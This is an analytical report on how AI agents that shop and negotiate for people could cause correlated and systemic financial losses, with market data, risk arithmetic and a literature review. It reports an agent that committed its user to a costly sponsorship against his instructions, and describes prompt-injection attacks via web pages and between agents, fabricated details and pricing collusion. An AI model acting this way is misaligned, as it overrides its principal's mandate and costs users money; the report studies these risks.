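# System-Wide Financial Risks from AI Agents That Negotiate and Buy for People

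## How AI agents buy, sell and bargain for people

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to take actions such as sending an offer or a payment without a person approving each step. In commerce, a buyer agent acts for a customer and a seller agent acts for a merchant. The principal is the person or firm whose money is at stake. The agent's mandate is the authority the principal gives it, which covers what it may buy, from whom and up to what amount. Buyer agents became widely available to the American public in the autumn of 2026, when Meta released its agent Muse in September and OpenAI gave the agents in ChatGPT a new way to pay in November.

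A bad purchase by one agent costs one customer some money. But many agents run on a few language models, so the same mistake could repeat across thousands of customers, affect them all on the same day, or hurt people who took no part in the deals. How serious this risk is depends first on which decisions people hand over to agents, how the order and the money then move, and how many purchases agents make.

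### One purchase from request to dispute

Suppose a customer wants a television for playing games, for no more than $600, by Friday. If she shops for herself, she can revise those wishes as she looks around. An agent has only her words, so it must decide what she meant and what to ask her. In the autumn of 2026, the card network Visa tested 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, telling them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for games. Visa wants agents to pay with its cards, so it had little to gain from a poor result.

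The agent next searches for products and compares them. When the customer did this herself, she picked the shops, opened the pages and noticed things she had not thought to look for. With an agent, she sees only a shortlist and never learns what the agent dropped. Shops can also limit the search by blocking agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported, so an agent may report a "best price" without checking the country's largest online store.

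Most shops post fixed prices, so there is no bargaining. When the price is negotiable, as with a used car or a supply contract, the person used to choose the opening offer, how quickly to concede and when to walk away. An agent that negotiates for them makes those choices instead, often with access to the worst price they would accept. Meta offers its Muse agent for this kind of job. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* lists negotiating a bill among its tasks, and Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) mentions selling a car.

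A person who clicks "buy" chooses the goods and authorises the payment in one act, so the mandate barely existed as a separate step before agents. When an agent does the choosing, somebody has to state what it may buy and how much it may spend. The customer still makes the final choice if the mandate covers only one model at one price, but a looser mandate might let the agent choose any gaming television under $600 this week.

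OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet takes a cautious approach to payment. The customer stores a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number that hides the real one from both the agent and the merchant, and the approval leaves a record of what she authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Her approval does little to help the shop tell honest orders from fraudulent ones. Riskified, which sells fraud screening and so has an interest in the result, tested ChatGPT's earlier checkout. The Paypers reported that Riskified found the orders lacked 34% of the data that fraud models typically use, and that some orders went through that good screening would have stopped.

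Delivery changes least, because the merchant still ships the goods and, under ChatGPT Wallet, still handles returns and customer service. Card protections still cover a television that arrives broken. Muse pays through Link, the digital wallet of the payment processor Stripe, and Link adds cover for lost or damaged goods and free returns on eligible purchases. Disputes are harder when the television works but plays games badly, because the customer did not choose it herself and may have to argue about what her instructions meant. Who should bear such losses is unsettled. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that six large banks warned of new fraud and payment risks in September 2026.

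Firms buy through the same steps as households, but with more paperwork. A department states a need; a buyer collects quotations, negotiates price and payment terms, and raises a purchase order; the accounts office checks the invoice against the delivery before paying. This is in one respect easier to delegate than household shopping, because the mandate already exists in writing, as spending limits and lists of approved suppliers. But bargaining matters more, since business prices are often negotiable. In 2021, Walmart began using a negotiating chatbot from the firm Pactum to settle terms with people at smaller suppliers. That software predates the current generation of language models. According to Konrad (2026), in *Data*, newer agents for office work, such as Skydive and Town, make purchases through Link.

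### Who makes the final choice

Most commonly, the agent only makes recommendations. Amazon's Rufus, Walmart's Sparky and Macy's Ask Macy's guide shoppers, who then make the purchases themselves. These assistants are borderline agents because they don't spend money, but they can still influence a lot of spending. Wahba cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business.

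Agents that buy after the user approves have also just entered commercial use. Muse has been available in the United States since 8 September 2026 and checks with the user before it completes a purchase. It had more than 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA*. ChatGPT Wallet opened to American Pro subscribers on 13 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. The user's approval can be a weak safeguard, because a customer who sees one television and a total can check the price but cannot easily check the search that led to that television.

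Agents that buy without a person's review are available only in narrow forms. Stripe lets eligible American users give the shopping agent Instinct a budget in USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, and Link creates a single-use card when the agent buys, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, a limit that is most useful when nobody checks each order. OpenAI expects its users to approve purchases in advance by category, amount or period, but the wallet does not yet offer this. Many customers may not want agents to buy without review. In a survey by the identity firm Okta, also reported by Digiday, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent do so.

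Agents that haggle with each other, each for its own principal, exist mainly in experiments and company trials. When Muse orders from a shop's website, it faces an ordinary sales page with a fixed price. Coin-Turk reported that the data firm Allium counted 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in all. At about five cents each, these look like fees for online services, and they are too small to bargain over. Agents could also end up haggling without anyone planning it, for example if a customer sends Muse to cut her phone bill and the phone company uses its own chatbot to respond.

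### What the protocols do

According to the AP2 documentation, payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. A protocol is a shared set of rules and message formats that lets an agent, a shop and a payment company deal with one another when that assumption fails. Some protocols are for completing the order, and others are for proving that the agent had permission to place it.

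OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for completing orders. In outline, the agent sends the shop a list of items, and the shop replies with the price, tax and delivery options. The agent then sends the customer's choice with a payment token, and the shop accepts or refuses the order. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol does a similar job.

ACP debuted in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, a feature that let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). Forkast reported that this version was gone by 4 March 2026, and OpenAI told CNBC that it had lacked flexibility. Merchants now use their own checkouts, while the AI finds the product and works out what the customer wants (Josef, *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift*, 2026). ACP itself remained in use, and Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, still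 recorded ChatGPT orders through it in late November 2026 (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026).

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles permission by turning the mandate into a digitally signed file. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, which stops matching if anyone later alters the file. *Agents of Commerce* explains that the first version used three mandates, including an intent mandate that set rules such as a price limit and the item's attributes. The current version has two, according to Eco. A checkout mandate lists the items and terms and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises payment from a particular card or account and goes to the payment companies. Each has an open and a closed stage. For the customer in the example, the open stage would specify "a gaming television, under $600", and the closed stage would specify one model, one shop and one price.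 She consents on what the AP2 specification calls a trusted surface, a screen that the other parties rely on to show her what she is agreeing to.

A signed mandate can show who authorised what, but not whether the agent chose well. If every agent of the same make overpays by $40 but stays within its spending limit, all the signatures are still valid.

Most agents don't use the checkout protocols either. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through the shops' ordinary pages, where the agent fills the cart and types in the details as a person would. That share was 15% in the week of 7 September, before Muse appeared in Forter's data.

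### How much agents buy

No reliable figure exists for the share of purchases that agents complete, but the best estimates put it below 1% of online orders. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it studied around Black Friday, but agents made well under 1% of purchases, Coin-Turk reported. Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders through Link from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. It had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period of 2025, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. The agent orders equal 0.05% of that total, but the two sums come from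 different years, and Link carries only part of Stripe's agent business.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Bain's two figures imply that an agent's order is about half the average size, but on Forter's network agents' orders are larger, averaging $218 against $98 for direct purchases. Each firm sees only its own customers, and nobody sees the whole market. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reported that retailers cannot connect agent visits to sales, partly because a shopper may compare products through an agent and then buy somewhere else. The published counts also do not separate business buying from household shopping.

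Purchases by AI agents are growing fast from almost nothing. Agent orders on Forter's network around Black Friday 2026 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, and at the end of November they were 16 times their level in the first week of September. Stripe's figures show that agent spending through Link rose 95% from the previous Friday to Black Friday. That was slower growth than in American online retail as a whole, where spending rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between the same two days, according to Adobe data reported by Coin-Turk.

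Some reports give much larger percentages, but they measure other things. RetailWire's *Did Holiday 2025 Mark a Shift Into the ‘Agentic Shopping’ Retail Era?* (2026) reported that Salesforce credited AI and agents with 20% of retail sales in the 2025 holiday season, a figure that includes personal recommendations and customer service. Bain forecasts that agents will account for 15% to 25% of American online sales by 2030, which includes sales that agents only influence, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Traffic is also measured separately from sales, and a Bain analysis that Wahba cites found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites.

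Estimates of AI commerce depend heavily on how it is defined. *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), by the research firm EMARKETER, puts "AI-driven commerce" at just under $50 billion in 2026, roughly 3% of American e-commerce. Digiday reported that the firm forecasts $1.44 billion in sales that agents complete from end to end, which would be about 0.1%.

If the estimates below 1% are right, a fault that hit every buyer agent at once in late 2026 would affect fewer than one in a hundred online orders. But agent orders are already concentrated. Muse placed 53% of those on Forter's network in the week to 29 November, less than three months after its launch.

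## Individual failures, systematic losses and systemic risk

If a buyer agent picks the wrong television because it misread one shop's confusing product page, its owner may lose a few hundred dollars. This is an individual failure, meaning a loss in one deal whose cause does not make losses in other deals more likely.

A systematic loss is one that many users suffer because of a general tendency in how their agents behave. If agents from one developer tend to accept a seller's opening price, their users pay slightly too much every day, even when all the software works as designed.

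A correlated failure happens when many agents fail together for the same reason, such as a model update or a common weakness. The cause often lies in the base model, the language model on which an agent runs. Agents of different brands may share a base model, so two customers who choose rival products could still have their agents make the same mistake at the same time, such as buying the wrong television.

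Systemic risk is the risk that losses pass to parties outside the original deals and impair a market or payment system. A shop that loses a sale to a rival loses money through a deal it took no part in, but this is ordinary competition and does not impair the market. Agents' mistaken orders would meet both conditions if they cleared out the stock of heaters in a cold week, so that people who had never used an agent could not buy a heater.

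"System-wide harm" covers systematic losses, correlated failures and systemic risk that has materialized. One event can fit several of these categories. For example, an update that makes agents overpay for a day causes a correlated failure, which becomes systemic if the overpayment disrupts a market. Systemic harm can also start with a single agent. A large manufacturer's purchasing agent could order so badly that the manufacturer goes bankrupt and its suppliers then go bankrupt too.

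### What the words mean in finance

In finance, "systematic" and "systemic" have different meanings. *Challenges in Identifying and Measuring Systemic Risk* (Hansen, 2014) describes systematic risks as economy-wide risks that investors cannot avoid by spreading their money over many holdings. An investor who puts all her money into one airline's shares can lose everything if the airline goes bankrupt. If she spreads the same money over 500 companies, one bankruptcy has little effect, but a recession still lowers the value of most of her shares at once. In standard models, investors can demand a higher expected return for bearing this risk.

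Systemic risk is the risk that financial markets break down or stop working properly. Hansen says its formal definition is much less clear. Some people use the term for a modern version of a bank run, some for a financial network in which shocks spread and grow, and others for the insolvency of a major institution. He cites a survey that found 31 ways to measure systemic risk, and he worried that there were so many.

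The term "systemic risk" has been vague from the start. Gerald Dwyer, in the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), traced it to policy debates rather than economic theory. He complained that the definition from the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries that cooperate on finance, would also cover an earthquake or a coup. He preferred a definition by the economist George Kaufman and the legal scholar Kenneth Scott, which is the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. They added that such a breakdown shows up as correlation among most or all of the parts. But correlation alone is weak evidence of a breakdown. Share prices often fall together while the stock exchange works normally, and a million agents could make the same mistake in a market that keeps working.

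The finance meaning of "systematic" needs two changes to fit AI agents. An investor's systematic risk is that the market may rise or fall, and she can expect some reward for bearing that risk. A shopper whose agent always overpays has a steady loss instead, and she gets no reward because she doesn't know about it. "Systematic loss" therefore means the steady loss here, and "correlated failure" means the shared swing. The common factor is also narrower, because a flaw in a base model directly affects only the people whose agents run on it, whereas a recession affects almost everyone.

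Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, keep the finance meaning of "systematic" and use it for risk that agents share through a common model. Their term is therefore closer to correlated failure than to steady overpayment. They argue that this shared exposure makes the risk from AI agents systemic.

Writers on AI also disagree about how much "systemic" should cover. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, use it broadly, including failures of a single model that many services rely on if the disruption is wide enough. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) limits the term to events that arise when agents interact and that damage a whole system or large parts of it. A bad update to a popular shopping agent could qualify under the broad definition but not the narrow one, since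 the agents need not interact.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats correlated behaviour itself as a systemic risk. It argues that agents with similar base models and overlapping training data may settle on the same strategy without colluding. This is plausible, but the paper also claims that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. Bank runs suggest otherwise, since depositors rush to withdraw at the same time without agreeing to.

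The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another way, tying the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this could miss smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. The same objection applies to shopping, where a cheap, modest model that places half of all agent orders could do more damage to a market than a very powerful one that few people use to buy things.

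### A million purchases

Some arithmetic shows why correlation matters so much. Suppose people make n purchases through agents, each purchase fails with probability p, and any two purchases have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if one purchase's failure has no bearing on another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The number of failures then has a variance of

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

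Variance measures how widely the results spread around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical distance from that average in the original units.

The formula above adds the variance of each purchase and a further term for each pair of purchases. A single purchase has variance p(1 − p). According to teaching notes from the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI), averages always add up, but variances add up in this simple way only when the events are independent. If they are not, each pair contributes a further 2ρp(1 − p). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million purchases, so even a tiny correlation can make the pair terms far larger than the sum of the individual variances.

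Now let each purchase have a 1% chance of losing $100. The table compares independent failures with failures that have a correlation of 0.01.

| Purchases | Expected loss | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $99 | $140 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $995 | $9,999 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $9,950 | $995,040 |

The expected loss is the same whether failures are independent or correlated. As the number of purchases grows, the standard deviation falls from 99% of the expected loss to 1% if failures are independent, but with a correlation of 0.01 it stays at roughly 100% however many more purchases people make.

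Insurance depends on that shrinkage. An insurer that covers a million independent purchases can charge $1 each for the expected losses and another 3 cents as a cushion. The cushion comes to $30,000, about three standard deviations of the total losses, so losses would exceed the premiums collected in roughly one in 700 batches of a million purchases. Each customer swaps a small chance of losing $100 for a certain cost of $1.03, before the insurer's expenses and profit.

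With a correlation of 0.01, a cushion of three standard deviations is nearly $3 million. The insurer would have to charge about $4 per purchase to cover an expected loss of $1, and many customers would rather go uninsured. Signing up more customers doesn't help, because they share the same risk.

With a correlation of 0.01, if one purchase fails, the chance that any other given purchase also fails rises from 1% to 1.99%. Somebody who compared a few hundred orders would probably not notice the difference.

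An ordinary fault can also produce this kind of correlation. Suppose a new base model is equally likely to be flawless or to fail on 2% of purchases, and nobody yet knows which. The average failure rate is 1%. Once the model's actual failure rate is known, the failures are independent. But for an insurer that must set its price beforehand, their correlation is about 0.01, and a million customers will together lose either nothing or around $2 million.

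The same correlation can also produce a much larger worst-case loss. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (Kadane, 2016) describes a model in which all the outcomes coincide with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. In the example, this means that all purchases have the same outcome in 1% of batches. In most of those batches every purchase succeeds, but in one batch out of 10,000 every purchase fails and the loss is $100 million. The average loss is the same as for the untested base model and the standard deviation is almost identical, but the worst-case loss is about fifty times as large. An insurer would need to know why agents fail together, because the correlation alone doesn't show how large the worst losses could be.

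Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general result. In their model, each agent's loss has one part caused by a shock common to all agents and another part specific to that agent. As the number of agents grows, the agent-specific parts average out and the common part remains. They measure this with expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring and would cost every user $50, while unrelated mistakes cost an average of $1 per user. The expected loss is $1.50 per user. With very many users, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is about $11 per user, and adding more users does not reduce it. Without the shared fault, that average would be $1.

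The proof is sound, but it assumes a common shock. Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet estimated the real ones. Separate evidence suggests that language models tend to give the same wrong answers in tests, but they won't necessarily make the same wrong purchases.

Insurers can also pool losses from agents with unrelated risks. A large insurer that covers houses, cars and ships could absorb a $100 million loss from shopping agents, because a bad model update wouldn't also increase its other claims. American Express has already taken on some of this risk. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reported that the company will protect eligible customers from charges that result from errors by certain AI agents. Agents still place so few online orders that a card company of that size could likely survive even if many of them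 failed at once, but its risk grows as agents account for more of its business.

### A loss without a failure

If a million $100 purchases each cost 2% too much, every buyer loses $2 and the total loss is $2 million, twice the expected loss in the earlier example. But buyers have no failure to report, because the television arrives on time, works properly and costs less than the limit in the buyer's mandate. The total loss also has almost no variance from one batch of a million purchases to the next.

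Insurance would be pointless here because, to refund each buyer $2, an insurer would have to charge each buyer $2 plus its own costs. Pooling never removes the average loss. It was still worthwhile in the earlier example because it turned an uncertain $100 loss into a predictable cost of about $1, but these buyers' losses are already predictable.

Risk measures based on the worst outcomes would also miss this loss. If every user loses exactly $2 every time, the worst 5% of outcomes are no worse than the average, so Nagaraj and Lee's measure would show no excess risk. Finding the overpayment requires comparing what the agents paid with what a careful person, or an agent on a different base model, would have paid for the same goods. The 2% figure is invented, but researchers have measured overpayment by agents in bargaining experiments.

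The $2 million went from buyers to sellers, so the economy as a whole may have lost nothing, at least at first. But the buyers are worse off, and they had authorized their agents to spend in their interest. The transfer can also change how sellers behave. If agents reliably overpay, a shop may earn more by learning how to exploit them than by offering a better television.

### Three tests

These differences suggest three tests for a loss whose type is unclear.

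If many users pooled their losses from individual failures, each would face a small, predictable cost instead of an uncertain one. Pooling would not do this for correlated failures, because they affect the whole pool at once. Systematic losses involve no uncertainty to remove, so each user would pay the same as before.

An owner can fix an individual failure by repairing or replacing the agent. If the loss is systematic, switching agents might save her $2 per purchase, but everyone who stays with the old agent still overpays. She also gains nothing if the new agent runs on the same base model and has the same flaw. When losses have spread through a market, she may lose money even though her own agent is working well.

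This test also identifies systematic losses that pooling can hide. Suppose a shared weakness in a base model makes 1% of purchases fail at random. An insurer that knows the rate can easily pool those losses, and each one looks like bad luck. But replacing one agent leaves everyone else with the same 1% failure rate, so the average loss of $1 per purchase across all users is systematic.

**Do people outside the deals lose?** Harm is systemic only if it reaches people outside the deals and the market or payment system works worse as a result. Buyers and sellers are inside the deal. It makes sense to count a card company or insurer as inside too if it has agreed to cover the purchase, since it charges for taking on that loss. Outsiders include a shopper who has no agent but pays a higher price, and a shop that cannot take payments because other people's agents have jammed the network. Hacker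 and colleagues similarly distinguish a simple sum of individual harms from a collective harm that exceeds that sum. A million overpayments of $2 add up to $2 million, but they don't stop anyone else from trading.

### Hard cases

**The Davos sponsorship.** Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny start-up in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One January evening he asked his AI agent to arrange it and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* article, the agent texted people connected with the event. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend. CBS News gives the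 price of the speaking slot as $30,000.

On the known facts, this loss looks like an individual failure. Pooling would easily cover it if such mistakes are rare and unrelated. The organisers, who thought they had a sponsor, were party to the deal, and nobody outside it is known to have lost anything.

But the cause might not be unique to Heyneman. Andrew Lee, founder of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. For example, a user might ask for a speaking slot at almost any event but also forbid spending. If Tasklet's agents usually settle that conflict by agreeing to pay, other users could get unwanted bills too. Lee's explanation suits his company because it puts some of the blame on the user, but it also makes the fault seem more likely to recur.

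One case cannot settle the question, but a researcher could give the same conflicting instructions to many copies of the agent, then to agents on other base models, and count how often each one commits the user's money. A card spending cap probably wouldn't have prevented this loss, because the agent made a promise by text message before any payment.

Suppose a bias in AI purchasing agents costs every user a dollar per purchase. This is clearly a systematic loss as long as the dollar simply goes from buyers to sellers. Over a million purchases, users lose $1 million, the same as the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $100 on each purchase. But users are unlikely to dispute a charge over a dollar, and replacing an agent saves its user only a dollar per purchase, which is hardly worth the time. So users may have little reason to fix the problem even when the total is large.

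The bias could still raise prices for people who do their own shopping, if sellers notice that agents tolerate higher prices and charge everyone more. Whether that counts as systemic depends on how severe the effect is. A one-dollar increase on a television leaves the market working much as before. But if good offers stopped winning sales altogether, sellers would have little reason to make them, and the market would no longer work.

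**A faulty update that causes wrong orders for one day.** Suppose a company updates its shopping agent on Monday morning, the agent starts ordering two of everything, and the company restores the old version that night. This is a correlated failure. Pooling losses among the agent's users doesn't help on Monday because they all have the same claim. Replacing one customer's agent would help only that customer, but because the failures share a cause, restoring the old version fixes the problem for everyone at once.

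Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a standard example of a common shock. It reaches every agent at a time nobody chose. A deliberate attack on the same agents could be worse because the attacker can choose the time, such as Black Friday. Muse alone places about half of the agent orders on Forter's network, so one error in Muse could affect a large share of those orders.

Even so, the harm might stay within the original deals. Customers would send the extra televisions back and shops would refund them, at some cost in postage and staff time. The harm becomes systemic if, say, the returns leave so many small shops short of cash that they cannot pay their own suppliers, or if the double orders use up stock that other people need. The same software error could therefore do much more damage just before Christmas than in a quiet week in February.

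If a major card network stops working for an afternoon, pooling losses among its users does little good because they are all cut off at once. Replacing an agent does not help either, because the fault is in the network. People who have never used an agent cannot pay for their groceries, and shops lose sales. This is systemic because the payment system has stopped working and people outside the original deals are harmed.

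The three tests show how far a loss reaches, but someone still has to establish whether AI agents caused it. If the network failed because of a power cut, the agents were affected by the failure but did not cause it. They would be part of the cause if, for instance, a small fault had made thousands of them retry their payments at the same moment and the extra traffic had brought the network down.

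## The argument for system-wide harm and its sources

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain in pairs over cars, houses and electronics, and found that some agents cost their users money. They wrote that agents "may also introduce systematic risks when being deployed at scale", citing six earlier works.

Elsewhere the paper warns of "systemic financial risks", and it does not seem to distinguish "systemic" from "systematic". Its experiment bears only on systematic loss, because each deal was separate and involved one buyer and one seller. No deal changed the price of the next one, and there was no wider market for a loss to spread through. Any case for systemic risk therefore has to come from the six works or from further reasoning.

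### The six works

Two of the six are legal analyses. Feliu's *Intelligent agents and consumer protection* appeared in a law and technology journal in 2001, around when researchers began to imagine software that would agree to contracts, pay and even settle disputes for its users. *Consumer law and artificial intelligence* (2018), by Jabłonowska and colleagues, is a research paper from the law department of the European University Institute. Legal analysis can show who would have to bear a loss and where the law leaves a gap, but not how often agents cause losses. Both works also came out years before ChatGPT, so they cannot be evidence of how today's agents behave.

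Rohden and Zeferino's *Recommendation agents* (2023) is, according to its subtitle, "an analysis of consumers' risk perceptions toward artificial intelligence", and the agents in its title recommend products rather than buy them. Perceived risk may well affect how many people use agents, but it is a poor guide to how much money agents lose, especially if each loss is too small to notice.

More evidence comes from *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research published between January 2022 and April 2024. It traces the dangers to four gaps in knowledge. Users give instructions over many steps, often unclearly. An agent's internal workings are hard to observe. Agents run in many different computing environments, where the same agent may behave differently. And agents deal with web pages, tools and other agents that they have no good reason to trust.

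Some of the failures they describe could easily happen in shopping. They cite research suggesting that an agent's step-by-step reasoning can amplify errors, because each step builds on the one before. An agent that misreads the width of a customer's wall will search for the wrong size of television, compare the wrong models and buy one that doesn't fit. In another study they cite, an agent had to share confidential notes with a colleague but didn't have his email address, so it made one up. They also describe an attack in which instructions written for agents on a web page change what an agent reports to its user. A dishonest shop could use the same method to make agents recommend its most expensive model.

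These are mostly demonstrations of what can go wrong, and a catalogue of possible attacks doesn't measure how common they are. The problems seem to have persisted, since *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a more recent security survey, still organizes the field around nearly the same four gaps.

According to *FinVault* (2026), which introduced a safety test for financial agents, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper against judging such agents by the share of tasks they complete, because some failures cost far more than others. For example, an agent that paid 99 invoices correctly but sent the hundredth payment, for $1 million, to a fraudster would have a 99% completion rate. Chen and colleagues proposed stress tests that check whether agents invent facts or fall for manipulated instructions. Some failures by shopping agents also cost far more than others, but a very expensive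 mistake by one agent is still an individual failure unless other agents are likely to repeat it.

The sixth work, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to supporting the claim. This long report by more than 40 researchers covers what can go wrong when many agents interact. It draws on real events, other people's experiments and three small experiments of its own, none of which involves shopping.

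None of the six papers could have measured losses across a market in which agents shop for the general public, because the latest appeared in 2025, the year before such agents became widely available.

### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues describe three failure modes, which depend on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one of the report's experiments, one model was trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Similarly, a firm with two purchasing agents might run out of printer paper because each agent left the order to the other. Miscoordination does not explain bad bargains between a buyer and a seller,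 because they want different prices. Hammond and colleagues also expect it to become less common as models get better at communicating.

Conflict, in the broad sense used here, happens when agents with different but overlapping interests reach an outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. A failed sale is a simple example. If a used car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $9,000 to a buyer, any price in between would leave both better off. But neither side's agent knows the other side's limit, so each may hold out for a better price until the deal collapses. More capable agents won't necessarily fix this, because holding out can be a sensible gamble for each side.

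Conflict can also involve many people at once. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One user doing this would be a nuisance, but if thousands did, the restaurants would look fully booked and then be half empty.

In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The report's main example is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which suggests that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. Those programs were not language models, but seller agents might learn to do the same without anyone telling them to.

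The report then lists seven risk factors for these failures. The used car and textbook examples in the table come from the report, and the others are illustrations.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example in buying or selling |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One side has information that the other lacks | A buyer agent cannot tell whether a seller agent is honest about a used car's condition |
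| Network effects | Connections between agents spread or multiply a fault | An update to one base model changes what thousands of shopping agents buy |
| Selection pressures | People keep whichever agents get results, including by bad means | Shops keep the seller agents that mislead customers most profitably |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop | Two pricing programs on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011 |
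| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make promises that are too rigid | A seller agent commits to a minimum price and loses a sale that would have suited both sides |
| Emergent agency | A group develops abilities or goals that no single agent has | No clear example yet |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit contact between agents | A seller agent passes hidden instructions to every buyer agent it meets |

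Network effects and security matter most here because they can turn one fault into many. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, so doubling the network would barely slow the spread.

Faults can also build up without an attacker. In another of the report's experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly, but by the eighth rewrite this had fallen below 60%. A product description might degrade in the same way as it passes from a manufacturer's agent to a wholesaler's, a shop's and then a customer's. However, GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and some of the prompts asked for a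 humorous tone, which probably made it more likely to change facts.

There is much less evidence for emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues call it speculative and know of no case of it among advanced agents. They also leave out almost all the benefits of having many agents, so their report cannot show whether the harms would outweigh the benefits.

### The argument in four premises

The six works supply parts of an argument that has four premises:

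1. Agents make costly errors or strike weak bargains.
2. Many users' agents share the causes of these losses.
3. Users and competition do not correct the causes quickly.
4. The losses pass to people outside the deals and impair a market or payment system.

If the first three premises are true, users will suffer systematic losses or correlated failures. Correcting the cause "quickly" means something different for each. If agents overpay by 2%, a fix within a month would prevent most of a year's losses, but if an update makes agents order two of everything on Black Friday, the harm would occur by that evening. Systemic risk also requires the fourth premise to be true.

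Agents can also damage a market without making any errors. Hammond and colleagues mention "hyper-switching", in which AI assistants constantly move their users to better offers. Suppose agents did this with savings. Banks lend out much of their deposits for years, and they pay low interest on many accounts because people rarely move their money. If agents moved savings every morning to whichever bank paid most, a sound bank could lose its deposits faster than it could turn its loans into cash. The bank could fail even though each agent had done what its user wanted, and the failure would also affect customers who had never used an agent. Better agents would make this problem worse, so fixing the errors described in the first premise would not remove all systemic risk.

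#### Do agents make costly mistakes?

There is good evidence that AI agents make mistakes. In Visa's tests, 43% of the shopping trips ended without a suitable purchase or suggestion. Mistakes also become more expensive once an agent can act. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which introduced a test of language models in finance, argues that the main danger then shifts from false statements to failures in carrying out tasks. If a chatbot invents a discount, the user may still check the price before paying, whereas an agent might already have placed the order.

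The best objection is that people make mistakes too. They forget to compare prices, buy things that don't fit and hate haggling, so an agent that overpays by 2% could still save money for someone who would have overpaid by 5%. Agents are also improving. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for the more capable models.

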